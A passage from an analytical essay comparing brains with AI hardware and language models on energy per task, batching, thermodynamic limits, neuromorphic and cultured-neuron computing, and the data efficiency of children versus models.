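Measuring the energy used per solved problem avoids this difficulty. Yang and Armour tested language models on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Among the 29 model set-ups that got at least 80 percent right, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours. Contestants have three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each, in which a brain uses 4 watt-hours. The most efficient set-up used less than half as much energy as a contestant's brain, and would still use less after adding Google's overhead. The least efficient used about twelve times as much as a brain.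 On this kind of problem, some machines already have resource parity in energy, though Yang and Armour kept their chips fully busy, which lowers the energy used per answer.

### Why busy machines use less energy

To write a token, a language model has to fetch parameters from memory, which costs far more than doing arithmetic with them. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them can take 64,000 times as much. But a chip that writes for many users at once can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them. Engineers call this batching. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token as

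E(b) = (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy that they share, mostly for fetching parameters, and m is the energy that each request adds. Suppose k is 10 joules and m is 0.2. A user alone on the machine pays 10.2 joules per token. With ten users the cost falls to 1.2 joules, and with a hundred to 0.3. Further users save little, because the cost can never fall below m.

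Yang and Armour measured energy use without batching by running seven set-ups on a server with eight H100s, one request at a time. Energy per token rose 6.6-fold on average (range 2.9 to 18.5), because the server's output fell to an eleventh while its power fell by only a third. Each token took 9.8 to 33 joules, or roughly 20 to 66 joules per word, which is three to eleven times the brain's 6 joules per word. An eight-chip server is excessive for one user, and a small model on a single chip would probably use less energy. Even so, a machine that serves one person loses most of the efficiency that makes language models appear to use little energy.

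Batching has limits even with plenty of users. The model must process each user's text separately and keep the intermediate results in memory, so long texts raise m and leave room for fewer users. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, compared batches of 16 with single requests, with ten-token replies in both cases. Batching cut the energy per token 6.31-fold when each request contained 512 tokens of text, but only 1.17-fold when it contained about 4,000. Larger batches also make every user wait longer for each token.

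A brain does not need batching, because the strengths of its connections are stored in the synapses the signals pass through and do not have to be fetched. It cannot hold 512 conversations at once, but a robot working alone has little to batch because it responds only to its own surroundings. The brain's energy advantage is most secure in this kind of work.

### Joules per operation

Olin-Ammentorp's other estimate counts signals at synapses. A neuron fires about 0.7 times a second on average, and a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ signals a second. At 20 watts, that is 3.5 to 35 trillion signals per joule. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) puts the energy of a single synaptic transmission at about 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 100 trillion transmissions per joule. This figure is higher, as expected, because it leaves out the energy the brain uses for everything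 else.

To compare this with chips, Olin-Ammentorp treats one synaptic signal as equivalent to one multiplication in an artificial network. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that used 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded that figure. Using fewer bits saves a lot of energy because the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

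Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, instead finds brains 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than digital hardware in sustained use, or about 30 to 3,000 times. Two assumptions account for most of the difference. Sharma credits the brain with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, because the higher estimates include processing within a neuron's branches and slower chemical signalling. And Sharma credits machines with 10¹² operations per joule, to allow for cooling, data movement and idle circuits. Rubin, Nvidia's chip for 2026, has a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹³ with 4-bit numbers. Each estimate of the brain can be set against either figure for machines:

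| Brain's operations per joule | Brain's efficiency relative to machines in sustained use | Brain's efficiency relative to Rubin's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp: 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3.5 to 35 times | 0.14 to 1.4 times |
| Sharma: 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ | 50 to 5,000 times | 2 to 200 times |

The sustained figure for machines is the fairer one to use, since the brain's 20 watts is also sustained. But nobody knows how many multiplications a synaptic signal is equivalent to. Sharma writes that a brain outperforms hundreds to thousands of watts of hardware at pattern recognition, but bases this on the operation counts, not on a test in which both did the same task. Energy per word or per solved problem is therefore better evidence about resource parity, and it is much more favourable to machines.

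### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy, a measure of disorder, cannot fall. A system that is equally likely to be in any of W states has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states and so an entropy of k ln 2. Erasing the cell sets it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves one possible state and no entropy. The surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the cell has lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so

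Q ≥ kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or 2.97 × 10⁻²¹, joules. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Experiments have confirmed the Landauer limit, according to *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022), but it applies only to operations that destroy information. Swapping two bits destroys no information, since a second swap restores them, so it requires no minimum energy. A computer built entirely from reversible steps could in principle use almost no energy. Takahashi and Hayashi add that such a machine can appear to learn without using energy if someone else supplies it with blank memory, so the energy used to prepare that memory must also be counted.

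### How near the limit is the brain?

Most estimates put the brain's energy use far above the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. One nerve pulse uses about 23 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), enough to erase 7.8 billion bits at the limit, according to *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020). *Information thermodynamics* (2024) gives about 10⁵ kT for sending one bit through a chemical synapse, about 140,000 times the limit, and about 5 × 10⁶ kT for storing one bit by learning. Levy and Calvert estimate in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021) that a neuron's computation uses 10⁸ times the physical minimum energy.

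Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, estimate that the brain uses 1.26 times the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit. They modelled groups of neurons as spheres and estimated from simulations that a brain can perform 6.24 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations a second. A related preprint, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), gives the rest of the calculation. It assumes that each operation erases 128 bits, which would take 2.37 watts at the Landauer limit, and that the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication. Wang (2026) called Ma and Guo's study pioneering in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, a commentary in the journal that published it.

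The dispute is mainly about how much computation the brain does with its power, since the estimates of the power itself are similar. In the abstract of their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert attribute 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication, a total close to Ma and Guo's 3 watts. Ma and Guo's number of operations is a theoretical maximum for 86 billion neurons, while the largest network they describe simulating had 15,600. With Sharma's central estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same calculation puts the brain about 800 times above the limit.

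A brain so close to the limit would also be vulnerable to noise, because random thermal motion easily flips a bit held in place by only kT ln 2 of energy. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) put the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 100 kT per switching. Neural networks can go somewhat lower because they tolerate errors, so this does not refute Ma and Guo, but it makes their result harder to believe. The brain probably uses at least thousands of times more energy than the limit, which would leave engineers plenty of room to do better.

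### How far can present chips go?

Litowitz and colleagues estimate that machines use about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the Landauer limit for the information in a token, assuming a typical 1.8 joules and 12 bits per token. If a spoken word counts as two such tokens, the 6 joules a speaker's brain uses per word are about 8 × 10¹⁹ times the limit, so the brain does no better on this measure. Both ratios are so large because brains and machines do an enormous amount of internal work for each word.

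Mamaluy and colleagues break down the energy a chip uses. Switching one modern transistor takes 30 to 50 attojoules (10⁻¹⁸ joules), only about a hundred times the practical minimum for reliable logic. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total takes 0.1 to 5 picojoules (10⁻¹² joules), because it involves thousands of switchings and their wiring. When the energy for moving data through the whole system is included, the operation takes 10 to 100 picojoules, so even a perfect transistor would leave most of the waste.

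Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient the present kind of chip could become. CMOS is the standard way of building digital circuits from silicon transistors. They wrote the energy of one operation as the cost of switching transistors plus the cost of charging the wires between them:

E = QN + CLNV²

Here Q is the energy per switching, N the number of switchings in an operation (and of wires charged), C the wire's capacitance per metre, L the average length of a wire and V the voltage. The estimate uses a plausible range for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 switchings and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and many random draws from those ranges. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100 after adjusting for the H100's longer numbers. One standard deviation is a factor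 of five either way, so the possible improvement could plausibly be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

That ceiling is 130 to 1,300 times Olin-Ammentorp's figure for the brain and roughly equal to the top of Sharma's range. Chips of the present kind could therefore probably match the brain in energy per operation, unless Ma and Guo are right. Matching it while serving a single user is harder. Ho and colleagues based L mainly on the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, so their ceiling omits most of the energy needed to fetch parameters from separate memory. They also excluded analog chips, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible logic, any of which might exceed the ceiling.

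### Will the brain keep this advantage?

In 2023, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argued that an AI far beyond human ability was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because its computations would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. The energy needed for a correct AIME answer makes that argument harder to maintain, at least for abilities near the human level. A machine may also use more power than a brain and still be cheap to run. Ho and colleagues reported that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Buyers therefore had little financial reason to demand brain-like efficiency. They have more reason now. Chung and colleagues describe energy as a critical bottleneck because new power sources take years to build.

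Energy efficiency has improved steadily but not especially fast. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling in the energy efficiency of graphics chips about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years. Chung and colleagues found that the B200, the successor to the H100, used a median of 35 percent less energy for language models at the same speed. Better models have not clearly added to these savings. Yang and Armour found no detectable trend in energy per point scored among models released between July 2024 and August 2026, because higher-scoring models tended to use more energy.

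The US Department of Energy has a more ambitious goal, a 100-fold gain in ten years and a 1,000-fold gain in twenty. At the historical rate, the gain over ten years would be about 13-fold. Mamaluy and colleagues argue that better digital switches alone cannot reach the goal, and propose analog circuits that replace thousands of switching operations with a few charge transfers. Such circuits might make up the difference, though they would make exact copying harder.

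The brain's energy advantage therefore looks temporary, and for language work, the more efficient models have already overcome it when they serve many users at once. The advantage will probably last longest over machines that work alone and must respond immediately. Those machines will probably need chips that compute inside their memory to match the brain.

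## Can engineers reproduce the brain's wiring, growth and self-repair?

Chips that compute inside their memory copy one physical feature of the brain. To match the brain physically, they would also need dense connections, three-dimensional construction, tolerance of damage, self-repair and growth. Wilczek expected engineers to take longest to match the brain's connectivity and growth, and they have made the least progress on these two. But a machine can run a densely connected network without dense wiring, which his count of connections doesn't take into account.

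### Connections without wires

A typical neuron has about 6,000 synapses, by Olin-Ammentorp's estimate, while Wilczek said in his talk that chips have perhaps a hundred connections per unit. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, are the fairest machines to compare with brains. Each circuit adds up the pulses it receives and sends out its own when the total passes a threshold. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the capacity of several such systems. *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which joins 64 small chips on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across.

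| System | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, one chip (2014) | 1 million | 256 million | 256 |
| Loihi 2, one chip | 1 million | 120 million | 120 |
| DarwinWafer, one wafer (2025) | 150 million | 6.4 billion | 43 |
| Darwin Monkey, 960 chips | 2 billion | 100 billion | 50 |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | 1,200 to 12,000 |

Wilczek's estimate of a hundred was good, and engineers have made no progress in increasing the number of synapses per neuron. Darwin Monkey has 2,000 times as many neurons as TrueNorth but only a fifth as many synapses per neuron. At DarwinWafer's density, a human brain's neurons would take 573 wafers, but its synapses would take between 15,600 and 156,000.

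These ratios describe machines filled to capacity, and a smaller model can give each neuron more connections. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) cites a model of the fruit fly's brain that ran on 12 Loihi 2 chips. The model had about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, or about 360 synapses per neuron. According to the published capacities, one chip could have held the whole model, so real wiring seems to be harder to fit than those figures suggest.

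Neuromorphic chips send each pulse as a small packet with an address, over wires that many neurons share, instead of running a separate wire for each connection. This works because electronics is so much faster than neurons. DarwinWafer runs at 333 million steps a second. If a packet took ten steps, a single shared channel could carry 33 million pulses a second, which is about what 48 million neurons would send at the brain's average rate of 0.7 pulses a second each. But the chip still has to store the strength and destination of every connection, so the constraint shifts from wiring to memory.

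Ordinary AI chips take this further, because a language model's neurons and connections exist only in software. In a fully connected network, each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before it, so a layer of 10,000 units gives each unit in the next layer 10,000 inputs, more than most neurons have. The largest models have over a trillion parameters, 100 to 1,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses. The gap in usable connections is therefore one of quantity, and the qualitative gap Wilczek describes applies only to physical wires.

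### Memory beside the computing

Synapses vary enough in size for each to store about 4.7 bits, which corresponds to 26 distinguishable strengths. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies this by the number of synapses to estimate the brain's long-term memory at 59 to 590 terabytes. The estimate leaves out other properties of a synapse, such as how reliably it releases its chemical signal. The largest of the 170 AI chips and systems in the survey he used held 288 gigabytes, 200 to 2,000 times less than his estimate for the brain.

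The gap for a single device has since narrowed. Qualcomm's AI200 card, which Patel and Singh list for 2026, holds 768 gigabytes, so matching a brain would take 77 to 770 cards. A large installation can now hold more than a brain. Google links up to 9,216 of its seventh-generation AI chips, each with 192 gigabytes, for a total of 1.77 million gigabytes, or 3 to 30 times a brain's capacity. Together the chips draw about 5.5 megawatts.

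Machines still lack a large memory in the same place as the computing. Designers can put memory right beside the arithmetic circuits, but the fast kind they use there needs six transistors per bit and takes up a lot of space. Each Groq chip carries only 230 megabytes of it, so one model with 70 billion parameters needs about 576 chips. Cerebras builds a single chip from a whole wafer and fits 44 gigabytes on it. The chip can read all of that in two millionths of a second, while an Nvidia B200 takes 24 thousandths of a second to read its 192 gigabytes from separate memory. But 44 gigabytes is less than a thousandth of even the low estimate of the brain's memory.

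A B200 can still use every number in its memory about 40 times a second, whereas an average synapse carries a signal less than once a second. The main drawback of keeping memory separate from processing is therefore the energy needed to fetch data, not a lack of speed.

Some manufacturers put the arithmetic into the memory instead. Samsung has built memory chips with small processors next to the storage cells, where data flows four times as fast as it can leave the chip, but the processors take space from the cells, so the chip stores less. Analog components that both store a parameter and multiply by it are the closest electronic equivalent of a synapse. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) reports that most commercial components of this type store just one bit each. Researchers are working on versions with many levels, but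 conductance varies between components, so 26 reliable levels are difficult to achieve.

### Building upwards

The fast memory packaged with AI processors already consists of thin layers stacked on top of one another. Stacking the processing as well would shorten the distance that data travels. Katti and colleagues estimate that the energy a conventional machine uses to move data grows with the cube of the system's size, so a system ten times as large would use 1,000 times as much. By their estimate, spreading memory among the processors reduces the growth to the square, or 100-fold for the same increase in size, and stacking memory that computes could reduce it to the power of 3/2, or about 32-fold.

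Heat is the obstacle to stacking chips in layers. A stack of n equal layers produces n times as much heat as one layer but has the same top surface through which to lose it. An H100 draws 700 watts and its processor measures 8.14 square centimetres, so it gives off up to 86 watts per square centimetre. A stack of ten would give off up to 860 watts through each square centimetre of its top surface. A brain produces little heat, and blood carries it away from the brain's whole volume.

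Neuromorphic chips are better suited to stacking because most of their circuits are idle at any moment, so they produce less heat. DarwinWafer uses 100 watts, an average of 0.14 watts per square centimetre. A stack of about 600 such wafers would give off as much heat per square centimetre as one H100, though heat from the middle of the stack would be hard to extract. The brain is also flatter than Wilczek's comparison implies. Its outer part, the neocortex, is a large six-layered sheet folded to fit into the skull.

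### Working around damage

Large chips have to tolerate defects because no factory can make a perfect wafer. If defects fall at random, the chance that a chip has none is

P = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area. Suppose D is 0.1. A chip the size of an H100 processor would then be perfect 44 percent of the time. The Cerebras wafer-scale chip has an area of 462 square centimetres and would be perfect about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

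Cerebras makes such chips anyway by dividing the wafer into some 900,000 small processors and routing signals around the faulty ones. At the same defect rate, an average wafer would have 46 defects, which would disable at most 46 processors if each defect hit only one. Zhu and colleagues instead tested their 64 chips before attaching them to the wafer. DarwinWafer also monitors itself for faults while running, and has spare circuits and chips to take over from those that fail.

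Brains recover from damage in a partly similar way. Adults replace few of their neurons, so after an injury the surviving ones have to take over new functions. When a neuron loses some of its inputs, changes in the cell can also restore its usual level of activity. The greater difference is that a living cell continually replaces its own molecules, whereas transistors don't repair their own wear. DarwinWafer can stop using a broken part but cannot repair it, so its number of working parts can only fall.

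### Growth from one cell

Growth is the property that chips are furthest from having. A single cell needs only about 37 doublings to become the brain's 170 billion cells. The human genome is too small to list the resulting connections. Naming the target of each of 100 trillion synapses among 86 billion neurons would take about 460 terabytes, while the genome's 3 billion letters, at two bits each, hold 0.00075 terabytes. The genome must therefore contain rules for how cells divide, move and connect, and experience determines much of the remaining wiring.

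Engineers have copied the later part of this process in software by training networks and deleting connections that contribute little. A neuromorphic chip can also change its wiring by rewriting its table of addresses. But these changes all happen within a fixed supply of circuits made at the factory.

Factories can make vast numbers of units by printing them. The Cerebras chip has over four trillion transistors, more than twenty times the number of cells in a brain, though a transistor is far simpler than a cell. So engineers do not need growth to make many parts. The benefits of growth are that it can fill a volume with intricate wiring and that it needs no factory.

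### Computers made of living neurons

One way to get hardware that grows is to use living cells. Researchers turn skin or blood cells into stem cells, grow neurons from them and place the neurons on a grid of electrodes. A computer sends information to the cells as electrical pulses and reads their firing as the response. This relies on the cells' natural ability to grow and doesn't show how to make other hardware grow, but it does test whether neurons outside a body can do useful work.

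In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs published an experiment in which cultures of neurons moved the paddle in the video game Pong. The cells received a predictable signal after a good move and noise after a miss. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* compares these cultures with dishes without cells, cultures that received no information about the game, and a simulated paddle that moved at random. Only the cultures that could sense the game improved. Human cells played worse than the controls in the first five minutes and better in the last fifteen.

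The company's best-controlled recent test used a simpler task. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, had 26 cultures steer towards food on a 6-by-6 grid. Over some 4,000 hours, they tried 1,296 ways of encoding the information and found 12 that worked consistently. With the best settings, cultures scored 1.18 times as much as a standard learning algorithm in one run of 150 moves, and 1.25 times as much in five runs of 30. Dishes without cells showed almost no learning, so the neurons contributed to the learning.

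The comparison with the algorithm is much less impressive than it sounds. The cells received one of three signals, depending on whether the food was ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind, and a three-line program could turn that signal into the correct move. The cultures and the algorithm each had only 150 moves to learn from, and each move took the cultures at least two seconds. A computer could have practised millions of times in the hours a culture needs. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* likewise found that neurons learned Pong more efficiently than three algorithms, but only when it limited the algorithms to real time.

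Cultured brain tissue has trouble keeping what it learns. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) describes training organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from mouse stem cells, to balance a virtual pole on a cart. They succeeded 46 percent of the time when an algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate as training, and 4.5 percent when the choice was random. After a 45-minute rest, their performance returned to its starting level.

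Cortical Labs has also shown 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game Doom, though they play badly. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the neurons and a learning algorithm together did better than the algorithm alone, which suggests that the cells helped. But Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, cites a warning by Sean Cole, who wrote the software, that the part that translates the neurons' firing into moves can itself learn to play and may then ignore the cells. A better control would keep all the software and replace the neurons' signals with random ones. Without that result, the demonstration is weak evidence that the neurons play the game.

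This hardware is spreading faster than its abilities are improving. In August 2026, Cortical Labs and its partners presented a rack of 20 units in Singapore, each using about 25 watts (Stan, 2026, *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*). There are plans for up to 1,000 units in Singapore and 120 in Melbourne (TechSpot, *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers*). At 200,000 neurons each, 1,000 units would have 0.2 percent as many neurons as one human brain, in 1,000 separate dishes. A unit uses about 500,000 times as much power per neuron as a brain does, presumably because most of the power goes to life support and electronics.

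These neurons live for up to six months, whereas many neurons in a brain last a lifetime. The brain's durability therefore depends on the rest of the body as well as on the neurons, so an engineer who wants to reproduce it would have to copy more than the brain.

### Does a machine need a brain's substrate?

Critics of imitating biology compare it to gluing feathers to an aeroplane, since an airliner carries hundreds of people across the Pacific without flapping its wings. The record of AI so far supports them. The models that solve competition mathematics and proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture run on conventional chips, which keep memory separate from processing and cannot grow or repair themselves.

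Hardware that resembles the brain more closely has achieved much less. Patel and Singh conclude that no neuromorphic chip can run the largest kind of language model, and that the biggest language models built from pulsing neurons are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those in general use. Loihi 2 systems have run small language models on as little as a tenth of the energy used by graphics chips for portable devices, according to *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026). The gap exists partly because developers have far better software for ordinary chips, so it is weak evidence of what brain-like hardware could eventually do. But it counts heavily against Wilczek's assumption that machines must acquire the brain's wiring and growth before they can match people at most cognitive work.

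Olin-Ammentorp replies to the critics that aeroplanes never replaced carrier pigeons. For centuries nothing else could fly a small message, and only drones now fill that role. By analogy, brain-like hardware may matter most for machines that work alone, far from a data centre. Katti and colleagues cite an insect-sized drone that steers by a Loihi chip, and an ant-inspired navigation system that finds routes through vegetation. Both benefit from using little power and from processing data next to where it is stored, though neither needs hardware that grows.

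Self-repair would matter for a machine that has to last without new parts, such as the space probes that Wilczek expects to go where human bodies cannot. If 1 percent of a machine's working processors fail each year and it needs 80 percent of its original number, it will last 22 years. Each doubling of the initial stock adds only 69 years, because the spares fail too. To last 1,000 years, the machine would have to start with about 18,500 times as many processors. A machine that could make its own replacements would need only energy and raw materials.

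Even this machine would not have to grow like a brain. Robots could replace its broken modules with new ones made in an onboard workshop, and each processor could still be flat and nonliving, like today's chips. But the workshop would have to manufacture chips, which nobody can yet do without a large factory and its suppliers.

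## Why do people learn from so much less data?

Resource parity covers data as well as energy, and machines are much further behind in data. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, say a child has encountered about 100 million words by age 13. Meta's language model Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 150,000 times as many words, at one to two tokens per word. The gap may be wider for the leading models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, says they are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, compared with about 200 million for a person by adulthood.

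Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The ratio of the words a model trains on to the words a child hears is only a rough guide to it, because the model and the child end up with different skills. A chatbot can discuss contract law in several languages, which no 13-year-old can do. A fairer test is to train models on about as much data as children get and compare what they learn.

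### Children get better at learning words

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compares word learning in children and language models. The data on children came from 1,841 toddlers aged 8 to 36 months, in three American English datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. Parents marked the words their child said on a standard checklist, at least three times for each child.

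Frank's model treats each word as a bucket. Every time the child hears the word, a drop falls in, and when the bucket is full the child starts to say the word. The chance that a child says a given word is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where δ is the word's difficulty and θ the child's ability. Ability grows with age:

θ = ξ + κ ln(t/18) + ln H

Here t is the child's age in months, ξ is how efficiently the child learns at 18 months, and H is the number of waking hours in a month. The exponent κ shows whether learning accelerates. If κ is 1, every drop is the same size, and if κ is larger, later drops are bigger. The odds of saying a word, P/(1 − P), grow in proportion to t^κ. Between 18 and 24 months a child's age rises by a third, so if κ were 1, the odds would also rise by a third. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so the odds rise 21- to 46-fold. The model estimated that κ was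 above 1 for 99.5 percent of children, and it fitted all five datasets better than versions without acceleration.

Children also seem to need fewer examples as they grow. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Within nouns, verbs and function words, children needed far fewer hearings to learn the words they learned later. Under Frank's model, if each hearing counted equally, children wouldn't learn many early words until adolescence.

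For the comparison, Frank trained GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019, on 24 million words of recorded conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Frank also trained 180 copies from scratch on 18 different amounts of this text, starting at half a million words. The models' exponents clustered around 1, which means that each doubling of the data removed about the same share of the avoidable error. That share was about 20 percent by Frank's fitted curve, whereas the share that children removed with each doubling rose as they grew.

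The steep curves alone do not prove that later hearings teach more. The curves would be just as steep, and the equation the same, if every hearing counted equally but a child always began to say a given word after almost exactly the same number of hearings. The falling number of hearings is better evidence, but it is not conclusive. The checklist mostly contains words that toddlers learn, so the rare words on it may be unusually easy. Another weakness is that parent reports record what a child says, so a child who simply becomes more talkative appears to have learned more words. Frank measured the models by how well they predicted words, which is a different skill from saying them.

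If the acceleration is real, part of it probably comes from growing up, since memory and the speed of recognising words both improve in these years. Children also learn how to learn. For example, a child who knows "cup" and hears "whisk" while looking at a cup and an unfamiliar object can guess that the new word means the unfamiliar object. Simpler speech from parents is a less likely cause, because parents do not adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and models have not learned better when researchers gave them simple text first.

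### Models with a child's ration of words

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants train models on under 10 million or under 100 million words, and this year they can also enter a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese.

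Entrants have come close to human performance on common grammar. One test shows a model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measures how often it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90 percent.

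However, GPT-2 scored only 65 percent on constructions that linguists think children seldom hear, and it was barely better than chance at judging how to form questions. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

The competition's rules also favour machines more than the word limits suggest. Entrants may go through the text ten times, so a model given 100 million words can train on a billion in total. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules limit data but not computing. The text also doesn't have to resemble what children hear. Only about 10 percent of the best model's training text was speech to children, and GPT-2 learned grammar equally well from Wikipedia and from conversations with children. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) beat the baseline in the multilingual track by 11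 points, partly by summarising and translating the English text. If another model does the translating, that model's training data ought to count too.

Meaning is harder to learn from so little text. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of what young children in 20 families heard, recorded by cameras the children wore. GPT-2 averaged 55 percent on a grammar test when trained on one family's speech, and scored 67 percent when trained on all 2.8 million tokens. On a test of everyday knowledge, such as which of two events is plausible, it stayed at chance, 50 percent. Models improved on all four of the study's tests when trained on up to 200 million words of invented dialogue, so the recordings may have been too few or too repetitive. But the models also had only the transcripts to learn from, whereas a child could see the cup a parent was talking about.

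### How much would bigger models help?

If each synapse counts as one parameter, a brain is at least 20 times the size of a leading model, for which Patel assumes 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from each token, so one might hope that machines will catch up when they grow to the size of a brain. Patel argues that size alone cannot close the gap, and one can check this with a formula known as a scaling law:

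L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss from too few parameters, and the third is the loss from too little data. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to many training runs.

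The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can have 1 percent more parameters or 1 percent more data. The first choice cuts the parameter term by about a percent of its value, and the second cuts the data term by about b percent. In the best split neither choice is better than the other, so

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The parameter term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together are (1 + b/a) times the data term. Now let the model have infinitely many parameters. The parameter term vanishes, so the data term can grow by a factor of (1 + b/a) before the loss returns to its old level. Since the data term is B/D^b, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

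(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites 0.34 for *a*, and Frank's fit for GPT-2 gives about 0.32 for *b*. These values give an eightfold saving, close to Patel's figure of about ten. If both exponents were one third, a model with 20 times as many parameters, about the size of a brain, would give a saving of a little over fourfold.

The saving is larger for a model that developers keep small so that it is cheap to run. According to Kim and colleagues, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, but some developers use 2,000. At that higher ratio, with both exponents again at one third, infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed about 180-fold. Even so, that would only reduce Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to about 80 billion.

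Patel's argument is sound for models that learn as present ones do, but the constants in the law depend on the training method. Kim and colleagues looked for a better method by limiting the training data to 200 million tokens without limiting computing. With ordinary training, the models soon began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text. A penalty on large parameters, up to 30 times stronger than usual, prevented this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Kim and colleagues projected that, at unlimited size, the combined method would need 5.17 times less data than the standard one. In a separate test on mathematical text, averaged models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the standard way on 73 billion.

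According to qlabs.sh's later *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), which used even less text, a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. This is a real gain at the scale of the text in a childhood, but it is only tenfold. It also can't be multiplied by the eightfold saving, because both come partly from using more parameters.

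*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests that brains learn from less data because they have far more connections than their data seem to warrant and change them in large steps, which leads them to general rules instead of memorised detail. The results with strong penalties fit the claim about connections, because larger models trained with those penalties kept improving on the same small text. Nobody has yet shown that combining many connections with large steps gives human sample efficiency.

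### Did evolution do the training?

The comparison may be unfair because a child does not start from nothing. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a LessWrong forum post published shortly before Patel's essay, argues that most of the gap disappears once one accounts for what people bring to a task. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, whereas an untrained network has to learn all this along with driving.

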